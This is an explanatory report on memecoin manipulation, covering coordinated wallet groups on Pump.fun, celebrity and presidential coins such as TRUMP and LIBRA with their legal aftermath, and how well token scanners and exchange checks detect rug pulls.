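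The signs included wash trading and what Mongardini and Mei call liquidity pool-based price inflation, in which a small purchase raises the price enormously. The 0.05 ETH purchase in an almost empty Uniswap pool, described at the start of this report, had the same effect. A purchase like that alone can put a token among the 707, so choosing tokens by their price rise also selects for manipulation. The 83% is therefore a good reason to distrust a price chart that shows a huge gain, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary memecoins are manipulated.

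Mongardini and Mei also found that 62.9% of the high-return tokens that suffered a pump-and-dump or rug pull had earlier undergone wash trading or price inflation. They conclude that token creators fake growth first and cash out later. But 62.9% is lower than the 83% for all high-return tokens, so it does not show that tokens with fake growth were more likely to end in a rug pull. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the 62.9% counts only manipulation that came first. Among tokens that price-tracking sites had removed, the equivalent figure was 86.67%. Mongardini and Mei think the creators of these tokens faked activity to qualify for a listing, then sold to the buyers the listing attracted.

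*Meme Coin Factories* (Szwajcok, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026), a large study of Pump.fun due to appear at the security conference CCS, sorts manipulation into five classes. Gafarov lists them as wash trading, hiding the creator's address, coordinated selling, copycat coins and social-media manipulation. The study also found a market for manipulation tools, so creators do not need to know how to write a bot.

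### Finding groups of wallets

In an October 2026 study of Pump.fun launches, Gafarov looked for wallets that repeatedly acted together, without first deciding which tokens were frauds. He linked two wallets if they repeatedly bought the same tokens at about the same time, had a common source of funds, signed transactions together, or sent their proceeds to the same place. He did not use wallets with very many counterparties, such as those of exchanges, to link others, because they would connect unrelated wallets. He also processed events in time order, so a wallet's grouping never depended on what it did later.

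Gafarov identified 23,710 groups. Connecting all wallets that had bought three tokens together would have put 94% of the wallets in one cluster. Of Gafarov's groups, 43% had only one wallet, typically a person who kept launching tokens. His results on coordination depend on the tokens involving a group of at least two wallets, which were just 26% of the tokens in which he detected a group.

Gafarov also found about 100,600 cases in which one address had funded at least three wallets that then bought the same token. In 40% of them, several of the wallets later sent money to the same destination. Only 8% of the funded wallets appeared in a single case, which suggests that operators reused them from one launch to the next. But the number of cases depends heavily on the method. In a 12-hour sample, it rose from 839 to 7,992 as he followed the money through more intermediate addresses.

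Purchase records can also be wrong. *Coordinated Sniper Cohorts on Pump.fun* (Kamat, 2026) reported a similar search for wallet groups, but Kamat withdrew all the numerical results in October 2026 because the purchase data included sales and missed many purchases.

Gafarov examined 51,912 tokens bought by at least two members of known groups. Members first bought about 11 seconds after creation on average, and other early buyers about 15 seconds after. Members took out 0.21 SOL more per token than they put in, compared with 0.04 SOL for an equal number of other early buyers with similar timing and spending. People who bought after the first minute together put in 2.34 SOL more than they took out.

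Many of these late buyers still had tokens to sell. Even if they could all have sold at the final price without driving it down, they would have lost 2.16 SOL per token. The groups gained much less than this, so most of the late buyers' money must have gone to other early buyers, creators and fees.

### Why following insiders loses money

Gafarov simulated an outsider trying to profit by copying insiders. The trader spent 0.05 SOL on a token after detecting a known group. The simulation covered four sets of groups, from all of them to only the largest, with four delays between one and five seconds and two assumptions about costs. In all 32 configurations, the trader lost money, averaging between 4% and 11% per trade. Buying random tokens lost about as much.

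Much of the loss came from buying late. In a separate test, Gafarov simulated buying tokens whose curves had quickly reached 10 SOL. This earned 5.4% per trade with no costs or delay. Fees and worse prices reduced the gain to 0.6%, and a one-second delay turned it into a loss of 9.9%. The test does not rule out a profit for traders who can buy within the same block, as the fastest snipers do.

A backtest can easily hide this problem. In a November 2026 study of ten periods on Pump.fun, Gafarov chose the best teams to follow after seeing how their tokens had performed. In the eight periods with a suitable team, an account starting with 1 SOL ended with between 1.10 and 11.32 SOL, though part of each balance was the estimated value of unsold tokens. When he instead tried to identify the teams from tokens they had already launched, 9 of 19 became identifiable only after their last launch.

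### When coordination is manipulation

Gafarov does not call any of these groups manipulators because, as in his work on rug-pull-like exits, he does not infer intent from the ledger. His price data support this caution. Among tokens with similar early activity, 2.7% of those with group members at least doubled in price after the first minute, compared with 2.1% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. Without that restriction, the figures were 8.8% and 2.8%, and tokens with members fell faster from their peak. This resembles a typical pump, but those tokens had also been much busier in the first minute.

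The groups may still have had an effect. Their purchases are part of the early activity, so adjusting for that activity may remove some of their effect. The comparison also had to leave out the busiest tokens, where a group might matter most. Still, the result means that a rise and fall in price, even with known wallets among the buyers, is not enough to show that those wallets pumped the token.

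The largest team that Gafarov found used 126 wallets to buy into about 95 tokens an hour, or 5% of all launches, and took out 1,629 SOL more than it put in. The curves of 53% of these tokens reached 20 SOL, compared with 21% for tokens that had looked similar before the team bought. Without the team's own money, 51% would still have reached that level, so other buyers must have supplied most of the rise. They may have been reacting to the team, or the team may have had information about which tokens would attract buyers. The team's tokens were hardly more likely to graduate than the comparison tokens.

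Almost nothing suggested that this team worked for the creators. Only 0.03% of the creators had exchanged SOL with its wallets, about the same as for tokens without a large team. The wallets sent 97% of their outgoing SOL to addresses that few others used, which suggests that the same person or group controlled them, but they look more like independent snipers than a creator's hidden wallets. Gafarov calls another set of 133 wallets a creator farm. It bought tokens from only 217 creators, 6% of whom had exchanged SOL with its wallets. Less than 1% of its tokens reached 20 SOL.

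Wallets that trade together can belong to many people. One set of 45 fast wallets sent SOL to 24,418 addresses. Gafarov thinks this looks more like a service paying its users than one operator collecting profits. If so, the wallets traded together because their users used the same software.

A token's creator who funds twenty wallets to make one holding look like twenty buyers is deceiving people, while a stranger who buys quickly and sells to later buyers may not have deceived anyone. A transfer from the creator to the buying wallets is therefore better evidence of fraud than how quickly those wallets bought or how much they profited.

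## Coins promoted by influencers, celebrities and presidents, 2021–2026

A deployer can fake trading with hidden wallets, but only outside buyers bring in new money, and most tokens attract very few. Some deployers therefore pay people with an existing audience to promote their tokens.

### How promoters get paid

The simplest way to pay a promoter is a flat fee. Kim Kardashian received $250,000 for a June 2021 post promoting EMAX to her more than 200 million Instagram followers. EMAX was the token of EthereumMax, a project with no connection to Ethereum. A promoter on a flat fee earns the same whether the token rises or collapses, so they have little reason to investigate it.

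Other promoters take tokens as payment. According to the SEC, the former basketball player Paul Pierce received more than $244,000 worth of EMAX tokens for promoting EMAX on Twitter. He also posted a screenshot of an account with much larger holdings than his own. A promoter paid this way has to sell the tokens to get cash, so the followers who buy them in effect pay for the advertising.

A promoter can also quietly buy a coin, recommend it to followers and then sell it to them, which lawyers call scalping. In 2021 US prosecutors accused the antivirus entrepreneur John McAfee of doing this with small coins in December 2017 and January 2018. They alleged that he and his associates made over $2 million from scalping, and that token issuers paid them another $11 million, which McAfee hid from his followers. He died in a Spanish prison in June 2021, before trial.

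Save the Kids was a token on BNB Smart Chain marketed with a charitable promise. Its promoters included several members of FaZe Clan, an esports group with many teenage fans. The token launched on 5 June 2021 at about 2 cents, and its price had fallen 93% by early July. Its website had described a limit on how much large holders could sell every 24 hours, but the code that went live reset that limit every 60 seconds.

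Stephen Findeisen, a YouTube investigator known as Coffeezilla, traced wallets to some of the promoters and concluded that one FaZe member, Frazier Khattri, had sold nearly all his tokens, worth an estimated $80,000. Khattri denied being behind the scheme and said he had lost money himself. FaZe expelled him and suspended three others, but later reinstated one who had not sold. The shortened interval is stronger evidence of fraud than the sales, because shortening it broke a published promise in a way that helped large holders, but it does not show which promoters knew about the change.

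### Returns after influencers' posts

*Crypto-Influencers* (Merkley, Pacelli and colleagues, 2024) examines about 36,000 tweets by 180 prominent influencers about more than 1,600 crypto assets in 2021 and 2022. The assets gained just under 2% on average in the first day after a tweet, then lost more than 6% over the following month. The pattern was strongest for small assets and for influencers who called themselves experts.

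Promoted penny stocks had followed a similar path. As with those stocks, price data cannot show how much of the rise the posts caused or which influencers sold their own holdings.

### What promoters must disclose

US law requires anyone paid to promote a security to disclose the payment and its amount. The SEC considered EMAX a security, and Kardashian's post included the tag "#ad" but not the amount. The SEC accused her of breaking the disclosure rule, not of fraud. In October 2022 she agreed to pay $1.26 million, which consisted of her fee with interest and a $1 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. Pierce settled for $1.4 million in 2023 over charges that he broke the same rule and made misleading statements.

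This rule may not apply to most memecoins, because SEC staff said in February 2025 that typical memecoins are not securities. The Federal Trade Commission's endorsement rules cover any product, but promoters need only disclose that they have a financial connection to the seller, not how much they received. Since October 2023, UK rules have required most crypto promotions to be made or approved by a firm that the financial regulator supervises.

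EU law has the closest match to the conduct prosecutors alleged against McAfee. Its definition of market manipulation includes holding a crypto asset, promoting it in the media and profiting from the effect on its price without disclosing the conflict of interest. But the rule covers assets that trade on a regulated platform or have a pending application to join one, so it may not cover a token that trades only on a decentralized exchange.

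Disclosure may also protect token buyers no better than it protected people who bought stocks promoted by spam. The rules may be more useful to regulators, because it is easier to prove that a promoter hid a payment than that the promoter knew a token was a fraud.

### The celebrity coins of 2024

After Pump.fun made it easy to launch a token, celebrities began to issue their own. In May 2024 Caitlyn Jenner and the rapper Iggy Azalea promoted new coins. Jenner later alleged that a middleman who had helped with hers had scammed her. Bubblemaps, a firm that maps connections between wallets, reported that insiders had bought 20% of Azalea's coin before she announced it and soon sold about $2 million worth.

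The best-known case that year was HAWK, the coin of Haliey Welch, who had become famous for saying "hawk tuah" in a street interview. It launched on Solana on 4 December 2024, quickly reached a market capitalisation of about $490 million, and lost more than 90% of it within hours. According to a later lawsuit, selected investors had paid about $2.8 million for 17% of the supply before the launch. That price valued the whole supply at $16.7 million, about 3% of the peak.

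According to press reports, one wallet bought 17.5% of the supply for about $1 million just after launch. That holding would have been worth about $86 million at the peak price, but the wallet sold it within 90 minutes for a profit of only about $1.3 million.

Welch said her team had not sold any tokens and had set high fees at launch to deter snipers. Even if that is true, early investors could still have sold, and whoever received the fees made money from the rush. Buyers sued the launch company and several people involved, but not Welch, over the sale of unregistered securities. Her lawyer said in March 2025 that the SEC had closed its inquiry without taking action against her.

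### TRUMP, January 2025

Donald Trump announced his memecoin on 17 January 2025, three days before his second inauguration. He wrote "GET YOUR $TRUMP NOW!", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Trump Coin Has Lost 97% of Its Value*. The token's website described it as an expression of support. Two companies linked to Trump's business, CIC Digital and Fight Fight Fight, kept 80% of the planned one billion tokens, to be released over three years. The issuers disclosed this allocation, which makes it harder to argue that they hid their stake.

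The price of TRUMP rose from under $1 to $75.35 in two days. One wallet spent about $1.1 million within minutes of the announcement and made up to $109 million, according to press reports. Chainalysis, a blockchain analytics firm, found that about half of the people holding TRUMP or Melania Trump's coin had never bought a smaller Solana token, and that 46.5% of buyers had created their wallet the day they bought (The Block, *Half of TRUMP and MELANIA memecoin holders never bought a 'Solana altcoin'*, 2025).

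The issuers of TRUMP and MELANIA sold tokens in a way that is easy to miss in a list of trades. According to BeInCrypto's *TRUMP and MELANIA Meme Coins Leave Retail Investors With $4.3 Billion Loss*, they deposited only their own tokens in pools on Meteora, with no dollars or SOL. Suppose an issuer deposits a million tokens, with 100,000 for sale at each of ten prices from $1.00 to $1.90. If buyers take them all, the pool contains $1.45 million, which the issuer can withdraw.

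In this process, the issuer's wallet deposits only tokens and later withdraws mostly dollars or SOL, without ever placing a sell order. The issuer has in effect sold tokens gradually, but an analyst who counts only insiders' sales will miss this, and one who counts liquidity withdrawals may mistake it for a hard rug pull. BeInCrypto also reports that TRUMP's main deployment address sent $94 million in USDC, a dollar-backed token, to the exchange Coinbase in December 2025.

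Analysts have counted the winners and losers from the Trump memecoin several times. Fortune (2025) and Mediaite's *58 Wallets Made Over $10 Million Apiece on Trump Meme Coin* reported the earlier counts, by Chainalysis. Lipton and Yaffe-Bellany first reported the latest count, by the analytics firm Nansen, for the New York Times. *Nearly a million investors lost a total of $4.9 billion*, a Singapore newspaper's reprint of their article, gives its headline figure in Singapore dollars.

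| Count | Covers | Wallets with losses | Their total losses | Gains reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | first 19 days | 813,294 | about $2 billion | about $100 million in fees for the issuers |
| Chainalysis | to May 2025 | 764,000 | – | $1.1 billion for 58 wallets |
| Nansen | to end of June 2026 | 988,905 | $3.81 billion | $4.04 billion for 492,285 wallets |

Nansen found that about two-thirds of the 1.48 million wallets that had bought TRUMP were losing money. Those wallets had lost an average of about $3,850, including paper losses on tokens they still held. One person can have several wallets, so the headline figure of nearly a million investors is only approximate.

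According to The Block's *Nearly 1 million wallets are down $3.81 billion on Trump's memecoin* (2026), the buyers as a group were about $236 million ahead. That cannot be the result for all buyers, because the issuers took out hundreds of millions of dollars that somebody had to supply. Paper gains may explain part of the discrepancy, but the count probably also misses many people who bought on centralised exchanges, whose trades do not appear on the blockchain. If so, total losses were higher than the reported $3.81 billion.

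Trump received only part of the $3.81 billion that losing wallets lost. Lipton and Yaffe-Bellany report that early buyers made most of the gains. Trump's financial disclosure for 2025 lists $636 million from the coin, described as royalties. That description does not separate trading fees from token sales, and the figure may not include his partners' share, but it is the best available measure of what he received. The fall in the coin's market value is a much worse measure. IBTimes UK puts it at $17.5 billion, more than four times the losing wallets' losses.

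Trump dismissed the criticism in 2026 and told reporters that outside institutions managed his money and that everyone was profiting from rising markets. The TRUMP coin was then trading about 97% below its peak. A White House spokesperson said the administration acted in Americans' best interest.

### MELANIA, two days later

Melania Trump promoted her own coin on 19 January. According to its website, 35% of the supply was allocated to the team, but Bubblemaps found about 90% in a single wallet at launch. TRUMP's price fell as buyers moved to the new coin, and both coins soon collapsed.

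About two dozen wallets bought MELANIA in the minutes before Melania Trump announced it. They spent nearly $2.6 million and made about $100 million, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Bound to Fail* (2026), which takes the figures from press reports. The buyers probably knew about the announcement in advance, though the trades do not show who told them. A sniper bot might buy a little of any new token, but a stranger would be unlikely to risk so much on one that nobody had yet confirmed as genuine.

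According to the subcommittee's report, MELANIA lost about $1.4 billion in market value within weeks, while IBTimes UK puts the total fall at $10.6 billion. The two figures cover different periods, but they probably differ mainly because they include different numbers of unsold tokens. Neither measures what buyers lost. BeInCrypto reports that TRUMP and MELANIA buyers lost a combined $4.3 billion, probably mostly on TRUMP.

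Hayden Davis, an American who ran the crypto marketing firm Kelsier Ventures with his family, acknowledged in February 2025 that he had helped launch the MELANIA memecoin. In October 2025, investors accused him and Ben Chow, a co-founder of Meteora, of using famous names to sell a series of fraudulent tokens. In their filing, the investors described Melania Trump as window dressing and did not accuse her of wrongdoing. Chow had earlier denied trading on inside information.

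### LIBRA, February 2025

Kelsier created the LIBRA token at 6:58 p.m. Argentine time on 14 February 2025. Three minutes later, President Javier Milei posted its contract address on X and said the project would fund small Argentine businesses. The price rose to about $5 within 40 minutes. Insiders held about 70% of the supply, and some wallets bought almost immediately. Bubblemaps traced one early buyer, who made about $6 million, to an address linked to MELANIA's creators.

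LIBRA's market capitalisation passed $4.5 billion before falling about 95% within hours. Eight wallets tied to the team withdrew $107 million, according to The Block's *Argentine judge clears Milei and 10 others in LIBRA case* (2026). That was about 2.4% of the peak market capitalisation. The money came from pools that the team had stocked mainly with its own tokens, as with TRUMP.

Estimates of buyers' losses cover different groups. Nansen found $251 million in losses, counting only wallets that lost more than $1,000. An investigative commission of Argentina's Congress counted 114,410 losing wallets and 36 that each gained over $1 million, according to Perfil's *Causa $LIBRA* (2026). Other counts put the number of people affected between about 40,000 and 74,000.

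Milei deleted his post that night and said he had not known the project's details. He later said he had acted in good faith and had only spread the word about LIBRA, not promoted it. Davis blamed the crash on Milei's withdrawal of support. In an interview with Findeisen, Davis said he had made about $113 million but was only its custodian, and denied that LIBRA was a rug pull. He also admitted his team had sniped the token, supposedly to keep other snipers out.

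Davis promised to put the money back into LIBRA, but in November 2025 an Argentine judge froze assets belonging to him and two other men, in wallets that held an estimated $100–120 million. Dave Portnoy, founder of the media company Barstool Sports, said Davis had refunded him $5 million of his losses.

### The LIBRA investigations

In November 2025, the congressional commission described LIBRA as a planned fraud and said Milei had given it essential help. Fifteen opposition deputies signed the report. The commission also noted that Milei had never explained how he got the token's contract address, which was not public when he posted it. The commission could not bring charges.

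On 23 October 2026 Judge Marcelo Martínez de Giorgi dismissed the criminal case against Milei, his sister Karina, Davis and eight others at the prosecutor's request. The judge found no "criminally relevant deception" and ruled that the events did not fit any offence. None of the eleven had given a formal statement as a suspect.

Much of the evidence came from the phone of Mauricio Novelli, a trader who had introduced Davis to Milei's circle. The phone contained an unsigned offer from Kelsier and a note that began "this is the final agreement as discussed with H.", according to Ámbito's *El celular de Mauricio Novelli, un supuesto acuerdo y los millones*. The Block mentions press reports that a note described three payments totalling $5 million. But forensic analysts could not show that Novelli had sent the note to anyone, and the judge said it did not prove a completed agreement. In the judge's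 view, the forensic unit's reports were also weaker evidence because one of its employees had opened confidential case files without permission.

Perfil reports that the judge also relied on the facts that the companies were real, the transactions were on the blockchain and nobody had promised a return. The point about the blockchain is weak, because a buyer cannot see from a public ledger who owns the wallets or what the owners plan to do. His stronger point was that promotion followed by a price rise and crash does not prove a planned fraud.

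There is much less doubt that insiders withdrew money. Perfil reports that the ruling mentions about $100 million in withdrawals and more than 40,000 buyers who lost money, although Ámbito attributes both estimates to the complainants. Davis had publicly claimed an even larger amount. LIBRA is therefore a well-documented case of insiders taking money out, but no court has found that it was a fraud.

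Milei said the decision had exposed a political operation against him. Maximiliano Ferraro, who had chaired the commission, called the decision a cover-up. Critics pointed out that Milei signed a decree in July 2026 appointing the judge's wife to a federal court, twelve days after the judge removed the investors from the case. An earlier president had first nominated her and the Senate had already approved her, so the timing alone does not prove there was a deal.

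The investors' removal mattered because they could have appealed the dismissal, and the prosecutor was not expected to. *Quiénes son los jueces de Casación que revivieron la causa $LIBRA* (Winkler, 2026) reported that the country's highest criminal appeals court agreed in early November to review the exclusion of two of them. On 1 December Martínez de Giorgi refused a request from anti-corruption prosecutors to reopen the case. He ruled that they had no authority over it because Milei had not posted as a public official, according to *Caso $LIBRA* (González del Solar, 2026).

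Two days later the appeals court removed one of the judges who were to decide whether the investors could return, according to The Rio Times' *Judge Removed From Milei Crypto Case* (2026). An automated newsroom wrote that article, so the removal needs confirmation from another source. As of 3 December the court had not ruled on the investors' return.

US proceedings have not established fraud either. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York froze about $57.6 million in USDC linked to LIBRA, but lifted the freeze in August. On 29 September 2026 a federal court in New York dismissed a civil suit against Kelsier, according to Perfil. The court dismissed the claims against Davis for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether he deceived anyone. The US Department of Justice also closed Argentina's request for assistance because it saw too little connection between the suspects and the alleged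 crimes.

### WOLF, March 2025

Davis launched another token, WOLF, on 8 March 2025, while Argentine authorities were investigating LIBRA. WOLF's name played on rumours that Jordan Belfort, the convicted stock fraudster portrayed in *The Wolf of Wall Street*, was about to release a coin, but Belfort had not endorsed the token.

WOLF's market capitalisation reached about $42 million, then fell by 99%. Bubblemaps reported that insiders had held 82% of the supply. It traced the creator's funding through 17 addresses and several cross-chain transfers to an address it attributed to Davis. The 82% share shows who could profit most from a sale, but not how much insiders withdrew or buyers lost. Davis gave interviews about LIBRA but seems to have offered no comparable public defence of WOLF.

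### What a famous name supplies

WOLF's market capitalisation peaked at about 1% of LIBRA's, although Davis was behind both. LIBRA's collapse may have made buyers more cautious, but Milei's endorsement probably explains much of the difference.

A well-known person's account shows buyers which token is genuine. One buyer told the Senate subcommittee that he had doubted TRUMP was real until he saw it on Trump's official account. He then put about $70,000 into TRUMP and MELANIA and lost about $60,000. Another buyer, a 20-year-old student, said TRUMP had "the veneer of an official government thing". He later bought a coin called NASA because he thought government agencies might now be issuing tokens, and lost money on that too.

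Buyers may also assume that a president has too much to lose to abandon a coin. The first buyer expected Trump to post about TRUMP again when the price fell. All three people in the subcommittee's report said Trump's promotion made the coin seem legitimate. Democratic staff chose and interviewed them, so they may not be typical, but their accounts are consistent with the large share of newcomers that Chainalysis found.

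A famous name can also make a coin easier to buy. The payment company MoonPay let people buy TRUMP and MELANIA with a credit card, and major exchanges listed TRUMP within days. Few anonymous deployers get that kind of help, and their buyers usually need a crypto wallet and some SOL before they can buy.

Knowing about the announcement in advance is valuable. An insider who buys an unknown token may wait hours without finding any buyers. People who knew when Melania Trump or Milei would post could expect thousands of buyers within minutes, so they could safely spend much more beforehand.

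Finally, a president can offer buyers access to himself. On 22 May 2025 Trump held a dinner for the 220 largest holders of TRUMP, who had spent about $148 million on the token, according to The Next Web's *Nearly a million investors lost $3.8 billion on the Trump memecoin*. Guests who wanted to meet the president may have had reason to buy the token even if its price was certain to fall.

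## Token scanners and exchange listing checks, 2021–2026

People who buy an unknown memecoin often rely on a scanner to check for known warning signs, and many wallets and price-tracking sites display scanners' results. Buyers of TRUMP, by contrast, could tell from Trump's own account that they had the right token.

### Three ways to check a token

Some scanners search a token's contract code for functions that could hurt buyers, such as minting, blacklisting or raising a transfer tax. On Solana, where most tokens share one program, they check the token's settings instead. Both checks show what the owner could do, including powers nobody has used yet.

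Other scanners simulate a purchase and a sale. One is HoneyCheck, which Cernera and colleagues used to find the honeypots that Telegram groups promoted. It gives a test address some ETH or BNB and calculates how many tokens a small purchase should bring. It then buys the tokens, counts how many arrive, and tries to sell them. In the example pool of 40 ETH and 250,000 tokens, a test purchase of 0.04 ETH should bring about 250 tokens. If only two or three arrive, the contract is keeping 99% of them.

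HoneyCheck found 1,492 honeypots among the 2,121 tokens the groups had promoted. In 1,286 of them, either the approval needed to sell or the sale itself failed. In the other 206, the trades went through, but the contract took more than 90%.

Reading a token's code and simulating trades can give different results. In a sample of tokens that other researchers had labelled honeypots but HoneyCheck had not, some contracts contained a function that could block trading, but nobody had used it. Both results were correct, since an ordinary buyer could still sell at the time of the simulation.

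A third type of scanner scores the market around the token. It may check how much the largest holders own, whether anyone can withdraw the liquidity, and what else the deployer has launched. Only this type of the three can warn of a soft rug pull, which is why *RPHunter* combines code and early transactions.

| Tool | Blockchains | What it mainly examines |
|---|---|---|
| Token Sniffer | Ethereum and similar blockchains | code, resemblance to known scams, a simulated sale, holders and liquidity |
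| GoPlus | many | dangerous powers in the code, and whether the token is a honeypot |
| Honeypot.is | Ethereum and similar blockchains | a simulated purchase and sale |
| RugCheck | mainly Solana | minting and freezing powers, liquidity, largest holders |
| Bubblemaps | several | transfers that connect the largest holders |

Bubblemaps shows each large holder as a bubble and links holders that have exchanged tokens, so a user can see that twenty apparent buyers may be a single buyer. RugCheck puts its findings in a single report, which Bitbond's *Rugcheck how to avoid token rugpull scams* recommends reading before buying a token.

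Some reassuring signs are also weak evidence of safety. *Catching the Rug* (Li, Nott-Whaley and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier Uniswap study in which 90% of the tokens that used a lock contract eventually became malicious. Most tokens in that study were scams, so locks did not necessarily increase the risk, but they offered little assurance of safety. Listing a website also proves little. Of the Solana tokens that Chen and colleagues labelled rug pulls, 14% listed a website, and only 29% of those links led to a genuine, working project site.

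### Missed scams and false alarms

The broadest independent assessment of detection tools is the published version of *SoK*, which Sun, Ma and colleagues presented in 2025. It lists 35 types of rug pull, drawn from 31 academic papers and 27 industry sources, and checks which types each of 13 tools could recognise. The narrowest tool covered 9 types (25.7%) and the broadest covered 22 (62.9%). Nine types were not covered by any tool.

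Tools can miss scams of a type they cover. The best detection rate on real cases was 55.6%, and it fell to 31.3% for rug pulls that combined several techniques. These figures don't measure how often the tools flagged harmless tokens.

Two commercial scanners missed many of the 1,492 honeypots that Cernera and colleagues had found with HoneyCheck. Honeypot.is flagged 856 (57%) and GoPlus flagged 138 (9%). The comparison is unfair to both, because HoneyCheck recreated the blockchain as it was when each pump began, while the commercial tools checked its current state. By then many creators had emptied the pools, and some may have lifted the restrictions on selling. Honeypot.is returned "unknown" for 388 of the tokens it missed and, more worryingly, rated 221 as low risk.

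On the 1,859 tokens that other researchers had labelled, HoneyCheck caught 90.2%, Honeypot.is 87.1% and GoPlus 59.6%. An investigator who runs a current scanner on an old token can therefore get a clean result for a proven honeypot. This is less of a concern for a buyer checking a live token, though the owner can still change the token's rules after the purchase.

Chen and colleagues compared four Solana scanners with their own detector on 117 confirmed rug pulls and 65 legitimate tokens. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

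| Tool | Rug pulls caught | Legitimate tokens flagged | Share of flagged tokens that were rug pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| RugCheck | 110 of 117 | 33 | 77% |
| Solsniffer | 114 of 117 | 55 | 67% |
| SolanaTracker | 95 of 116 | 1 | 99% |
| Solana Rug Checker | 42 of 117 | 20 | 68% |
| Chen and colleagues' detector | 109 of 117 | 0 | 100% |

The last column is called precision, and the share of rug pulls caught is called recall. Solsniffer did barely better than a program that flagged every token, which would have had a recall of 100% and a precision of 64%. RugCheck missed only seven rug pulls but flagged half of the legitimate tokens.

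The test should have been easy, because the median legitimate token was over a year old and had about 41,000 holders, while the median rug pull had nine holders. Some tools even flagged USDC and USDT, the two largest dollar-backed tokens. Their issuers can mint and freeze tokens, so a tool that checks for those powers will find them, but few buyers would call either token a rug pull.

Chen and colleagues chose their own detector's main threshold using the same 182 tokens on which it achieved perfect precision, so that result is less impressive than it looks. The detector also considers only tokens that have almost stopped trading, so researchers can use it to count finished rug pulls, but it cannot warn buyers. The team later checked 100 tokens that it had cleared in their larger sample and found that nine were rug pulls, most of which had unfolded over several days.

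### Predicting a collapse

Machine-learning models often do much better than this in published tests. *RUGSCREENER* (2025), a model that analyses the network of transfers between a token's traders, reached a balanced accuracy of 95.7% on 500 rug pulls and 500 harmless tokens. Balanced accuracy averages the share of rug pulls and the share of harmless tokens that a model classifies correctly.

How far a buyer can trust a clean result depends on how common rug pulls are. Suppose a model correctly classifies 95.7% of rug pulls and 95.7% of other tokens. If half the tokens it checks are rug pulls, about 4% of the tokens it clears will be rug pulls. If 76% are rug pulls, as in Chen and colleagues' Solana data, the figure rises to about 12%.

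Some models may also have learned from information that no buyer would have had. *TM-RugPull* (2026), a dataset for early detection, criticises earlier public datasets for not strictly separating what was known before a collapse from what happened afterwards. A model trained on tokens' whole histories can learn to identify rug pulls by the halt in trading that follows them, and would then be much less accurate on tokens that are still trading.

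Li and colleagues avoided this problem. They collected data on 6.4 million Solana tokens from 30 November 2024 to 30 June 2025, nearly all from Pump.fun and about 98,000 from Raydium. Their models used only data from the first five minutes of trading, including the number of buyers and sellers, the SOL they spent and how the price moved, to predict whether a token would count as a rug pull an hour after launch. They trained the models on earlier tokens and tested them on later ones.

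The researchers counted a token as a rug pull if the value in its pool fell by 99%, or if it went without trades for more than 80% of its lifetime. Neither condition requires evidence of fraud, and the second includes joke tokens that attracted no interest. Their predictions of which tokens will fail quickly may be useful to a buyer, but the results do not show that the models can recognise a dishonest creator. The researchers also removed tokens that met the definition within five minutes, so the results exclude the fastest collapses.

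The paper reports precision and recall only as a combined F1 score, which is high only if both are high. It also reports a correlation between predictions and outcomes, in which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The best model for Pump.fun had an F1 score of 0.79 and a correlation of 0.39. According to the paper's label counts, 61% of the Pump.fun test tokens were rug pulls, so a program that labeled every token a rug pull would have had an F1 score of 0.76.

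These figures imply a precision of about 73% and a recall of about 86%. The model would have flagged about half of the tokens that survived the hour. Buying only the tokens it cleared would have cut the risk of a quick collapse from 61% to about 30%, which is a useful reduction but still a high risk. This calculation assumes that the label counts and the scores describe the same tokens. The two are hard to reconcile for Raydium, so the Pump.fun estimates are best treated as approximate.

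Models trained on Raydium tokens were nearly useless on Pump.fun, where their correlations were close to zero, and one trained on Pump.fun tokens did worse than chance on Raydium. Training on both platforms improved the results for Pump.fun but worsened them for Raydium. The researchers conclude that the models are not ready for real use.

### Whether five minutes is soon enough

Half of the rug pulls that Chen and colleagues labelled took more than about 35 minutes to reach the first profit-taking, so a warning after five minutes would come before most insiders had cashed out. It could help people who had not yet bought. Existing holders could try to sell, but the warning adds no money to the pool. If they all sold at once in response, the first sellers would get the best prices and the warning would cause the crash.

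The warning would come too late to affect snipers, who buy within seconds of a token's creation. By the fifth minute, they may already have sold to the people the warning is meant to protect. Half of the tokens that graduate from Pump.fun do so within five minutes of creation.

Slower schemes leave more time to warn buyers. Li and colleagues cite a BNB Smart Chain model that checks for wash trading and gave an average of 3.8 hours' notice. They also cite a model trained on 40,000 Solana launches that reduced simulated losses by 56%. Loss reduction is a more useful measure than accuracy because missing a large fraud costs buyers more than missing a token with two holders.

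*Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts which traders are worth copying. Three AI agents based on a large language model assess the coin, the trader's wallet and the timing. On historical data from 6,000 memecoins, the wallets it chose earned an average of 14% per coin, but someone copying them would have earned an estimated 3% because they bought later and paid trading costs. In Gafarov's simulations, described earlier, people who followed insider groups lost money in every configuration. A 3% return in one historical test is too small to outweigh those losses, particularly if many people start copying the same wallets.

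Any published test may also go out of date. Luo and colleagues describe how deployers adapt to what scanners and websites display. Li and colleagues trained on only the latest three months of data because the signs of a rug pull keep changing.

### What centralised exchanges check

An exchange can ask a token's makers for documents and refuse to list the token if these are inadequate. Coinbase, the largest US exchange, reviews a token's legal status, compliance risks and code security. Since the end of 2024, EU rules have required trading platforms to consider whether an asset's technology is reliable, whether the asset may be linked to fraud, and what record its issuer and developers have. New York's financial regulator requires the firms it licenses to have policies for both listing and delisting coins.

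Exchange listing checks keep out most tokens that are only a few hours old, which excludes most hard rug pulls. They protect buyers much less against insiders who sell. Major exchanges listed TRUMP despite its large insider allocation, which the issuers had disclosed. Exchanges can accept a disclosed risk that later costs buyers a great deal.

Exchanges also have to supervise market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell a token so that others can trade it. A token's issuer often lends the market maker a large supply to do this. If the firm sells the borrowed tokens but places few buy orders, the result for buyers resembles a soft rug pull.

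In March 2025 Binance expelled the market maker for the MOVE token. It said the firm had sold about 66 million tokens the day after the December 2024 listing while placing few buy orders, and had made about $38 million. Binance froze the proceeds to compensate users. Earlier that month it had taken similar action over two other tokens, one of them issued by the scanner company GoPlus. A scanner could not have recovered the MOVE money, but Binance acted more than three months after the sales.

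An exchange may hesitate to punish a market maker that brings it a lot of business. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2024 that Binance's own investigators had accused a large client, DWF Labs, of manipulating several tokens, and that Binance later dismissed the head of their team. Binance said the evidence was insufficient, and DWF Labs denied the allegations.

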